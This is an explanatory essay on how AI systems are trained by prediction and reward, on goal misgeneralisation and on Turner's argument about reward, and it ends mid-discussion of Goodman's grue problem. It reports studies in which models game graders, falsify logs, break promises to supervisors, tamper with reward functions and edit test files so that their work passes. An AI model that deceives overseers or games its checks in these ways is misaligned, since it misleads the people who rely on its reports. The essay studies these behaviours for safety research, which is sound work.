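# Training AI by reward or by stated goals, and whether high reward shows that the intended concept was learned

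## How AI systems are trained, and where the intended goal comes in

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, changing them bit by bit so that the system's output comes closer to a set of examples or earns a higher score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 independent experts, contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, in which people write the instructions that a program follows. As a result, a trained system usually contains no line of code that states its goal. A developer who wants it to pursue a particular goal has to convey the goal indirectly, through the choice of texts, examples and scores, or write it down and then find a way to get the system to act on it.

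Suppose a company is building a chat assistant that people will use for many things, including asking whether rice left on the stove overnight is still safe to eat. The company wants the assistant to give correct advice about food safety. Correct food safety advice is then the *intended concept*, meaning the concept that the developer wants to guide the system's behaviour, both in training and in new situations.

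### The stages of training

Training begins with *pretraining*. Developers gather an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, filter it, and train the network on *next-token prediction*, which means assigning high probability to the word or word-piece (the *token*) that actually comes next, given the text so far. For leading models this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is called a *base model*. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that base models complete text and do not follow instructions. Given the question about the rice, a base model may continue with a sound answer, since the internet has many of them. It may also continue with four more questions, or with a forum user's claim that he has eaten old rice for years and never been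 ill. All of these are likely continuations, because the developer has supplied and filtered the text but has not specified that correct advice is the goal.

The next stage is *supervised fine-tuning*. The developer supplies demonstrations, which are requests paired with the kind of response an assistant should give, and trains the network to predict those responses. The company might commission a few hundred questions about leftovers, with a good answer to each. OpenAI used roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human annotators for InstructGPT, its instruction-following model of 2022. *From Tokens To Agents* notes that modern systems often train on millions of demonstrations, some written by humans and some generated by machines.

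Demonstrations work less well for qualities that have no single right wording. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, lists safety, politeness, tone and creativity among them. Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing the ideal one, and *reinforcement learning* can use such judgments. The system produces its own responses, something scores them, and the algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score, called the *reward*, is a number computed during training that determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces the preceding behaviour. The system being trained is called the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action or output a probability in each situation. If the assistant answers the rice question with "throw it away" seven times in ten and "reheat it thoroughly"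 three times in ten, those proportions are its policy for that question, and a higher reward for the first answer increases that answer's share.

The rules of a board game can supply the reward, but for a chat assistant somebody has to produce it, and paying a person to score every response would cost too much. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers therefore train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which of two responses people would choose, and use its score as the reward. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the saving in human labour as the reason. The developer supplies a collection of comparisons, along with any guidance the raters received.

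The company's raters might be sensible people with no training in food hygiene. They will mostly prefer correct answers, but they will also lean towards answers that sound careful. The reward model will learn both preferences, because both help to predict the raters' choices. Sounding careful is then a *proxy* for correct advice, which means that it accompanies the intended concept in training but may not do so elsewhere.

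Some tasks don't need a judge of this kind. A program can compare a sum with the known answer or run code against tests, and the result becomes the reward. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on such "verifiable" rewards, Verma (2026) writes that preference tuning teaches taste against a learned judge, while verifiable rewards teach judgment against a program. A program is harder to sway with a pleasing answer than a rater is, but it checks only what its author thought to check, and nobody has a program that checks advice about leftovers in general.

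Brown and Young (2026) note in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that frontier systems typically go through all of these stages. Developers intend some of the stages to shape the values the system will act on. The details are mostly private, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies make their most advanced models.

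Olmo 3, a family of smaller models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage, so anyone can see what the developers put in. For the version that reasons step by step before it answers, the main ingredients were these:

| Stage | What the developers supplied | What the training favoured |
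|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, then 100 billion more chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge | The token that came next |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2.3 million worked examples | The response in the example |
| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs of responses, one marked as better | The better response over the worse |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts, each with a method of scoring | Responses with high scores |

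The larger model took about 56 days from the start of training to its evaluation. About 47 of those days went into pretraining and its extensions, so most of the computing time went into a stage where the main training signal was what text comes next.

For the 200,000 pairs used later in training, Ettinger and colleagues took the "better" response from a large model and the "worse" one from a much smaller model of the same family, without any human comparing them. "Better" therefore stood for "came from the stronger model". Training on this contrast worked better than further imitation. In a test on a development version, further imitation of the stronger model's responses lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas training to prefer those same responses over the weak ones raised it to 72.9. But the label is a proxy, and training on it would also teach any habit that the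 strong model had and the weak one lacked.

The reinforcement learning stage used several kinds of reward. A mathematical answer received 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Code was run against a set of test cases. If a prompt set constraints, small functions checked them, and the response received 1 only if it met them all. For general conversation, another language model scored the response's quality between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison. The question about the rice would count as general conversation, so the reward for an answer would be another model's rating of it.

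Here the developers did put instructions into words, in a prompt telling the judging model how to score, but the model being trained received only the score. The developers' intentions also shaped the training data. After finding that one fictional character appeared 1,284 times in their conversation data, they limited every such character to at most ten appearances. That decision affects what the model practises, although it is not reflected in any reward.

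### What it can mean to have learned a concept

If training ends with high reward, the company might announce that its assistant "has learned what safe food is." People use that phrase to make three different claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim about the assistant's conduct is that its network represents the concept, which is a claim about its internals. It means that some pattern in the network's computation separates safe food from unsafe food, and that the rest of the computation could use this pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how deep learning produces such representations without anyone coding them. Pretraining may well be enough to produce this one, because a network that tracks which foods spoil will better predict text about kitchens. A system can represent a concept without acting on it, as when a model has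 a serviceable representation of fraud but never commits fraud.

A developer may instead mean that the system's behaviour agreed with the concept during training. For the assistant, this means that its answers to the training questions matched correct advice. High reward supports this claim more directly than the others, provided that the scoring was right.

The company wants the concept to guide the assistant in new cases. If correct advice differs from some substitute for it, the assistant should give the correct advice. The new cases that matter most are often *out of distribution*, meaning they differ in kind from those seen in training.

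A system can represent the intended concept and give answers that agree with it without being guided by it. Suppose nearly everyone who asked about food in the training data had good reason to worry. They asked about rice left out overnight, chicken from a warm car, or a tin with a bulging lid. The right answer to those questions was always to throw the food away, and the assistant learned to give it. The rewards were correct, but "say whether the food is safe" and "tell people to throw it away" would have produced the same answers to all of those questions and earned the same reward.

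Then somebody asks about a two-year-old jar of honey that has gone cloudy and grainy. Honey does that and is still fine to eat. An assistant guided by food safety would say so, while one following the other rule would say to throw it out. That second assistant might correctly explain, in answer to a biology question, that honey keeps well because it contains too little available water for most microbes. Its advice would still follow the other rule, despite this knowledge and a perfect training record. The mistake would also be hard to notice, because needless caution looks so much like prudence.

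A real language model would probably handle honey correctly, because it has read so much about it. But those rewards would not explain its success, since they fitted both rules equally well. The explanation would be something else, such as its pretraining or the way the algorithm tends to generalise.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, raises a similar concern. A model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does not serve the person, might come to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs. Anthropic presents this as its current understanding of how training on a narrow behavior affects a model more broadly, and the document gives no experimental evidence for this example.

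Brown and Young trained agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Reaching the object earned a reward of 1, and each step that didn't reach it earned -0.1. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, over 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs. For example, an agent trained on the red cross could be offered a red ring and a black cross. Its training objective doesn't specify which of these to choose.

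The choices were fairly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, fitted to some of the pairs, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back. Among agents trained on only one object, shape tended to matter more than colour. A developer who meant "go to red things" but trained the agent only on red crosses could therefore have seen excellent results in training and then watched it walk to a black cross. The agents are tiny and learned from images of mazes without prior training on human text, so their preference for shape is little evidence of what a language model would favour. The experiment also measured only choices, not what the networks represented internally. It does show that agents can behave competently and consistently in new cases where the training reward had not determined which object they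 should choose.

### Signals, statements and the meaning of a high score

One question is whether a developer conveys a goal better through signals, such as examples and rewards, or by stating it directly. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, called approaches that learn from examples of good conduct indirect, because they rely on our recognizing good conduct when we see it rather than on specifying moral principles upfront. He thought these approaches don't avoid the moral question, since someone still has to decide whose conduct the system should learn from.

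Stating the goal directly is attractive in the case of the honey. The company could write, "Tell people whether the food is safe, and say so plainly when it is." That sentence covers honey even though its author never thought of honey. But it has to be understood as its author meant it, and Gabriel recalls King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Developers also have to get a trained network to act on the sentence at all. They can put it in the instructions the model receives in use, or train the model on it. Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution, and *Claude's new constitution*, the post introducing the document, describes using the text to generate example responses and rankings of responses. A stated goal may thus reach the weights through prediction and reward, so training by stated goals is less distinct from training by reward than it first sounds. It is therefore more useful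 to ask what the statement adds to the examples. Anthropic cautions that Claude's behaviour may not always match the ideals in the constitution.

The other question is what a developer can conclude from high reward. Strictly, it shows only that the policy's outputs scored well under the scoring method used, in the situations that came up. To conclude that the system will act on the intended concept, the developer also has to believe that the score tracked that concept, which can fail even while the score looks fine. Verma describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell. The developer also has to believe that training settled on the intended rule and not on another that would have scored just as well. In the kitchen example, every reward was correct, but a perfect score would not have shown which rule the assistant had learned.

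## What prediction and reward each do to a model

In both training by example and training by reward, an algorithm changes the model's weights using nearly the same operation. Neither version of the operation includes a statement of the developer's goal. This is relevant to the common inference that a system trained on reward will end up wanting reward.

### The two updates

Let x be a prompt, y a response, and π(y|x) the probability that the policy gives to y after x. The letter θ stands for all of the weights together. The symbol ∇, the *gradient*, stands for the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest, and the learning rate α sets how far the algorithm moves in that direction. The updates are then:

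Prediction: θ ← θ + α · ∇ log π(y|x), where y is text that somebody supplied

Reward: θ ← θ + α · r · ∇ log π(y|x), where y is the model's own output and r is its reward

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) gives both gradients in this form (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). The reward rule is the simplest *policy-gradient* method. It goes back to *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992), which named this class of algorithms REINFORCE and showed that their adjustments lie along the gradient of expected reward. The logarithm is convenient because a long response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and taking logs turns that product into a sum with one term for each token.

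Suppose the assistant has only two possible answers to the question about the rice, "throw it away" and "reheat it thoroughly". A single adjustable number z, called a *logit*, sets the probability of "throw it away", which is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start z is 0, so p is 50 per cent. The assistant answers "throw it away" and earns a reward of 1. The algorithm then changes z by the learning rate times the reward times the gradient of log p, which is 1 − p, or 0.5 here. With a learning rate of 1, z rises from 0 to 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and p rises to about 62 per cent.

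If a human demonstrator had written "throw it away" and the assistant had been trained to imitate that reply, the step would have been 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability would again have risen to about 62 per cent. Nobody could tell from the new weight which kind of training had taken place. *Policy Gradient*, a set of lecture slides by Grosse and Ba, makes the same comparison for a network that labels images of digits. When the network happens to pick the correct label and receives a reward of 1, its update is the same as if it had been shown that label.

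The updates differ in who produces the response and in the number that multiplies the gradient. A reward of 0 leaves the assistant as it was, and a reward of −1 for "throw it away" would have cut that answer to about 38 per cent. Reward also acts only on what the model actually produces. If the assistant gave the right answer once in a thousand attempts, reward would on average have nothing to strengthen until the thousandth, whereas a demonstration could raise the right answer's probability at once. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) accordingly treats supervised fine-tuning as a special case of reinforcement learning in which a teacher produces the responses and the multiplier is always 1. (The multiplier in practical algorithms is usually an *advantage*, which measures how much better a response did than expected.)

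The two methods overlap further when developers fine-tune a model on its own best outputs. Suppose the model writes ten answers and four pass a check. REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, averages over all ten answers, but the six failures contribute nothing. Imitating only the passing answers averages over four. Both methods therefore update the model in the same direction, but the REINFORCE step is four-tenths as long. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves the general result. A developer who keeps the good answers and discards the rest is therefore in effect training by reward, even if the code has no variable called "reward".

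The developer's purpose can affect the prediction update only through the choice of text, and the reward update only through r. The words "correct food safety advice" appear in neither update. Any description of the goal stays in the system that computes r, as with the judging model used for Olmo 3, and a reward of 1 for being correct is the same as a reward of 1 for sounding careful. The gradient also depends on the model's current weights, so what a reward strengthens depends partly on how the model produced the response.

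### Turner's argument

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning probably wouldn't produce a *reward optimizer*, which he defines as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He was disputing the idea that a trained system seeks reward, which is a natural assumption because people often describe reinforcement learning as training a system to maximise reward.

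Turner started from what reward does in training. It usually arrives after an action and changes the weights, and the policy doesn't observe it while choosing the action. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, and each press triggers an update. The update strengthens the computations that led the robot to pick up the trash, which were presumably about trash, cans and the movement of its arm. It would strengthen the thought "this will get the button pressed" only if that thought was already occurring and had helped to cause the action. Turner saw no more reason to expect that thought in an untrained robot than to expect a robot working in a blue room to think, "If I put this away, the wall will be blue."

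The robot might later become clever enough to understand what the button does. It could then press the button itself, but it could also foresee that this would train it to press buttons and that it would then put away less trash. If its decisions are based on getting trash put away, it has a reason not to press the button. Turner thought that most other goals would give an agent the same reason, so he expected an agent to settle on pursuing something that had accompanied reward in training before it could settle on pursuing reward itself.

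From this Turner predicted that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) would not come to value their reward signal above other things. He also concluded that a reward function should not be read as a ranking of outcomes by how good they are, since the effect of reward is to reinforce. Turner acknowledges an older slogan, "utility ≠ reward", which expresses the related idea that reward may have optimised an agent that does not itself optimise for reward.

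The update formula supports the conceptual claim fairly directly. It does not settle the forecast, because the forecast depends on what the model is computing when it receives the reward.

Turner later narrowed the argument. In November 2022 he corrected his statement that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it, which isn't true in general, and said instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. In 2023 he added that the essay concerns *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without building a model of the world to plan with. He had allowed from the beginning that agents might care about reward to some lesser degree, as people do. In a footnote that is in slight tension with the rest of the essay, he guessed that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat pizza without enjoying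 it.

### Objections, and some systems that do pursue reward

*Convergence theorems* in reinforcement learning give conditions under which an algorithm is guaranteed to find the policy that earns the most reward. If pressing the button earns the most, an agent that meets the conditions ends up pressing it. Turner replies that real agents don't meet them. Value iteration, a classic algorithm, keeps a table with an estimated value for every situation and passes high values back from each situation to those that lead to it, so a huge reward on the far side of the world eventually draws the agent there from anywhere. Real agents don't learn this way because they can't try everything. A robot that tried every available action would soon wreck itself, and a person who never takes cocaine can't learn from the experience of taking it.

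This seems right about the theorems. But the lack of a guarantee that an agent will pursue reward isn't a reason to think it won't. Steve Byrnes, who defended much of the argument in the comments on Turner's essay, would have changed "won't try to maximise reward" to "won't necessarily try to maximise reward".

Some systems are built to pursue reward. A chess program that looks ahead and picks the move with the highest estimated chance of winning selects for reward on every move. Nobody in the debate denies this, and Turner's later note on the scope of his argument excludes such programs. Learned planners are harder for his argument to account for, because a model-free method can produce them.

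Suppose a small network with no memory learns by REINFORCE to pull the left of two levers, because the left one gives a reward. If the reward moves to the right lever after training, the network will keep pulling the left one. It learned an action, and Turner's description fits it well. Now suppose a network has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and is trained by the same rule over many rounds in which the rewarded lever sometimes changes. With its weights frozen, this network will pull the wrong lever a few times after a change and then switch. Its behaviour follows the reward, although the rule that trained it involves no planning.

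That example depends on showing the network its rewards. A language model normally sees no running score while it writes an answer, so to pursue reward it would have to work out how its answer will be scored from the instructions, visible tests or what it has read about training.

In a related dispute, Turner imagined an agent that had learned to fetch raspberries, at a reward of 1 each, and then faced a maze with a blueberry worth 100. He thought it might avoid the maze because it could foresee that the blueberry would retrain it to want blueberries. A commenter, jacob_cannell, found this combination bizarre, because an agent able to predict how a reward would change its weights could also predict the reward, and so would go for the blueberry. They differ over how the agent judges its plans, which its skill at prediction doesn't determine. An agent that ranks plans by predicted reward takes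 the blueberry, but one that ranks them by values that earlier rewards instilled may well not.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised an objection based on selection. I would guess that most readers of the exchange think it has held up better than the other objections.

A system that understands the world well can follow the policy "do what I expect to be rewarded" or the policy "try to complete the task". Real rewards never match the task perfectly, so the first policy will tend to score a little higher, and training favours what scores higher. Lukas Finnveden added the case of human feedback, where a model can almost always gain something by reasoning about which answer the rater will like. For example, the company's raters overrate careful-sounding answers, so a model can gain by sounding careful.

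Turner had anticipated an argument from selection. He replied that selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies it, and that evolution selected people for reproductive success without making it their aim. Christiano agreed that people don't effectively pursue reproductive success, but thought they have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, which further selection would strengthen. Evolution shows that selecting for something needn't produce a creature that aims at it, but not that such a creature is unlikely. Christiano's point about imperfect rewards gives a definite reason why a capable model might come to aim at reward. That reason is strongest when a person or another model does the scoring, and weakest when the score and the task coincide, as in checking a sum.

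### What language models changed

Unlike Turner's robot, which starts with no knowledge of rewards, a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning, reward functions and machines that seek high scores before it receives any reward.

In December 2025 Turner revised his position with this in mind. He still held that reward is not by definition what a trained system aims at, and that reward functions don't represent goals in realistic settings. But he withdrew one of his arguments for the forecast. He had argued that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it took hold early in reinforcement learning, when the system wouldn't yet know what reward was. Pretraining removes that obstacle, because a model can have thoughts about reward from the start, and reward can then strengthen them. The 2022 essay had mentioned pretrained language models as a case he hadn't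 yet analysed. Turner also gave two other reasons why he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely. Models may absorb from their reading the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward, and apply it to themselves. It also now looks easy to make a model prioritise reward on purpose, perhaps just by telling it to.

He still predicted that ordinary training would not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and he said what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show a system trained by reinforcement learning that, when forced to choose between completing the task and getting a higher reward signal, chooses the signal more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks. The behaviour would have to come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that taught it. The system would also have to act on the signal itself, for instance by changing stored values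 or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. A stricter companion prediction also requires evidence that the model wasn't merely acting out stories about AI, such as a replication in a model whose pretraining text contained no such stories.

As evidence to date, Turner cited a 2024 Anthropic experiment on *reward tampering*, which means altering the mechanism that computes the reward. The researchers tried to lead a Claude model gradually towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the function was plainly broken. He thought this matched his essay's prediction.

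It is fair evidence that the training gave the model no strong pull towards the signal. It is weaker evidence about whether models choose ordinary actions to get reward, since a model could work out what will score well on every task without ever tampering with the code that computes the score. Turner accepts that experiments have not covered this, because different motives can produce identical behaviour. He also sets aside specification gaming, such as writing a program that just returns the answers the tests expect, because a model can find an unintended way to score well without having any interest in the score. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, echoing texts about AI, or treating reward as a means to something else.

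### When varied training favours attention to the grader

Later researchers have mostly studied a broader tendency than the one Turner defined. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it has some internal picture of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what will score well. The *grader* is whatever scores the output, whether a reward model, a set of tests or a monitor. A model can be reward-seeking without wanting to tamper with anything. It may seek reward for its own sake or for some other end, such as avoiding modification, and it may do so in coding tasks but not in conversation.

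Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to encourage this, because attending to the grader is a general strategy that raises reward in many environments. In a toy model of this argument, let p be the share of a system's attempts at a task in which it reasons about the scoring, s the average reward of those attempts, and l the average reward of the others. The expected reward is p·s + (1 − p)·l, and a policy-gradient method raises the logit of p at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(s − l).

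If reasoning about the scoring adds 0.2 to the reward but occurs in only 1 per cent of attempts, the habit spreads at a rate of about 0.002. At 50 per cent, the rate would be 0.05, about 25 times as fast. A rare habit therefore spreads very slowly at first. Meanwhile, the system gets better at the task itself, so the reward for attempts without the habit rises towards the reward for attempts with it, and the habit's advantage shrinks. In a single environment, that advantage may well disappear before the habit has spread.

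Training on many environments can change the balance. Suppose that reasoning about scoring carries over fully from one environment to the next, while the skills each environment calls for don't carry over at all. Every environment then reinforces the habit of reasoning about scoring, while each skill improves only in its own environment. While the habit is still rare, the number of environments needed for it to become common is roughly inversely proportional to the share of attempts that show it at the start. A habit that starts out in one attempt in 1,000 needs about ten times as many environments as one that starts out in one in 100. Under these assumptions, pretraining matters a good deal because it sets that starting share.

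However, the model's assumptions favour the result. Skills such as arithmetic also carry over between tasks, and reasoning about the grader may not help on average. A system could even reach a perfect score without any concept of reward, by memorising a good action for every training situation.

### Evidence from models in 2026

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, reports a rise in metagaming during the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Metagaming is reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. The post compares *checkpoints*, or saved intermediate versions, from a stretch of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve o3's capabilities and came before any safety training. Metagaming became more common over this stretch in tests of both capability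 and alignment. In one test, where a model records readings above a permitted limit and can falsify the log, metagaming increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Metagaming also rose in newer training runs.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not treat this reasoning as harmful in itself, and they report that successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments over the same period. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical response, re-examines the published transcripts and questions whether they support the conclusions drawn from them. The doubt is reasonable, because a model's statements about reward can mean many things. A better test would change what a model believes about its grader and check whether its behavior changes.

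Højmark and colleagues ran such a test using synthetic document training, which means training a model on generated texts that resemble ordinary pretraining text, such as memos, news articles and papers. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite style, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party favours and never showed an AI complying. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured how closely the style of the code matched the grader's preference.

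The parties' preferences must conflict for the design to work. In early trials the documents described only one party's preference, and models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. A model that adopts the grader's style in that case may be trying to please the user. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

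They applied the method to four o3 checkpoints, using three style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the late checkpoints favored the grader's preference more than the early ones did, whether the competing preference came from users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents gave two of those other parties conflicting preferences, the balance between them changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the late checkpoints had just become more responsive to documents of any kind. The increase in favoring the grader was clear on some sets of tasks but doubtful on others.

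Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the test on honesty. In a coding task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can finish the job only by breaking that promise. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
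|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so learning that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty made little difference. Learning that the grader wanted honesty lowered the rate to 9 per cent. A second test, with the falsified logs, also showed a small gap early and a large one late.

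These results count against a strong reading of Turner's forecast, that training leaves models indifferent to reward, but they don't meet the conditions he set for being wrong. Breaking the promise gets the task done, so the late checkpoint chose both reward and task completion over honesty, and it didn't try to tamper with the reward signal. It may have had a strong drive to count as having solved the task, which is closer to a drive for reward than to what the developers wanted, but not quite a drive for reward. A transcript that Højmark and colleagues describe as cherry-picked comes closer to meeting Turner's conditions. A user asked for an odd number, metadata revealed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the late checkpoint gave an even number. On tests built to provoke such choices, the o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts.

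Training that rewards cheating strengthens a model's tendency to write code in the style the grader prefers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks where they learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version. The average shift in coding style towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

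Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's own reports, which show less direct signs of the same thing in its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor reading the network's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training, and when researchers steered the network against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This last result suggests that the model's reasoning about graders affects what it does.

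The evidence for growth over training comes mainly from a single run of one family of models, and from short tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a finding of no reward-seeking in another model would be hard to interpret. The o3 that people used had further training after the o3 checkpoints. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, this released o3 scored lower than two of the checkpoints, and a reader suggested safety training as the reason.

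Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the released model. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent of attempts. In the test with the falsified logs, it fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The later training may have taught the model to behave well for the intended reasons, or to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which, because both would produce the same honest logs.

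## Why the same reward fits more than one concept

The released o3's honest logs fitted two explanations, just as the assistant's training answers about old food fitted two rules. The general name for this is *underdetermination*, the condition in which the same evidence or training data fits several incompatible hypotheses or goals. Applied to reward, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training covers only some of the situations in which the system will act.
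2. In the situations it covers, the intended concept and some proxy recommend the same actions.
3. Reward depends only on the system's actions and their outcomes.
4. So, in training, a system guided by the proxy earns the same reward as one guided by the intended concept.
5. So high reward does not show which of the two the system has learned.

Premise 1 is true of most of what people want from general-purpose systems, though not of noughts and crosses, where a program can practise every position. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) note that covering every situation in training is becoming infeasible as reinforcement learning moves into open-ended settings.

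Premise 3 holds for the update rules in the previous section, where the developer's purpose reaches the model only through the number r. A developer can relax this premise by scoring more than the final answer. If the company also scored the assistant's written reasoning, an assistant that wrote "old food, so throw it away" above its advice about the rice would lose reward. But written reasoning is also an output, and a model could learn to write the approved reason while its advice followed the other rule. Scoring the reasoning leaves fewer rules that earn full reward, but probably more than one.

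The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Taken strictly, this premise requires that the proxy and the intended concept never disagree in training, but in a large training set they may well disagree occasionally. A small calculation shows how much those disagreements matter.

### A coin and a wall

The example simplifies CoinRun, a video game that Langosco, Koch and colleagues used for experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A policy has to go left or right. It receives two cues, one for a coin and one for a wall. Each cue is a number that is positive when the object is to the right and negative when it is to the left. The coin's cue is 1 or −1, and the wall's is 2 or −2, perhaps because a wall fills more of the screen. The policy multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results to get z, and goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

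Both weights start at 0, so the policy's probability of going right, p, is 0.5. In the first level, the coin and the wall are both to the right. The policy goes right, reaches the coin and earns a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, each weight rises by the reward times (1 − p) times the cue. The coin's weight becomes 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the wall's becomes 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. In the same level, z is now 0.5 × 1 + 1.0 × 2 = 2.5, so the policy goes right about 92 per cent of the time.

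The developer then moves the coin to the left and leaves the wall where it was. The coin's cue becomes −1, so z is −0.5 + 2.0 = 1.5, and the policy still goes right about 82 per cent of the time. The reward was correctly given for reaching the coin, yet the policy mostly walks away from it. More training in the original level makes this worse. A second rewarded step there raises the probability of going right, with the coin on the left, to about 85 per cent, and the wall's weight remains exactly twice the coin's as long as the two objects stay together in training.

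If the coin had strength 2 and the wall strength 1, the same reward for the same action would give the coin a weight of 1.0 and the wall a weight of 0.5. With the coin on the left, the policy would go right only 18 per cent of the time. The rewards are identical in the two versions, so the difference comes from the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to favour some of the solutions that fit the data over others.

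Suppose next that the coin and the wall lie on opposite sides in 10 of 1,000 training levels. A policy that always goes to the coin has an average reward of 1.000, and one that always goes to the wall has 0.990. Both earn the same reward in the other 990 levels, so the difference of 0.010 is the only evidence of which object the policy is following. A developer who saw 0.990 would probably be pleased and might attribute the shortfall to imperfect skill.

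Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version. They call a level *distinguishing* if a policy that is best for the proxy can fall well short on the true goal there. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and suppose total reward per level runs from 0 to 1 and training may stop once average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, some policy is good enough to pass training but pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. In the example α is 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of a perfect score has not ruled out the wall-follower. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, because its likelihood depends on the inductive bias, which the proof does not cover.

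### Grue, and following a rule

Nelson Goodman posed a version of this problem in 1955. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which seems to support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Goodman called things *grue* if they are green when observed before some future time t, and blue when observed after it. Every emerald examined so far is also grue. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) explains that the evidence supports "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although that hypothesis predicts that the next emerald observed after t will be blue.

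David Hume argued long before Goodman that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions. According to *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025), Goodman accepted this but asked why we regard "all emeralds are green" as a legitimate conjecture (his word was *projectible*) and "all emeralds are grue" as a silly one, when the data support both.

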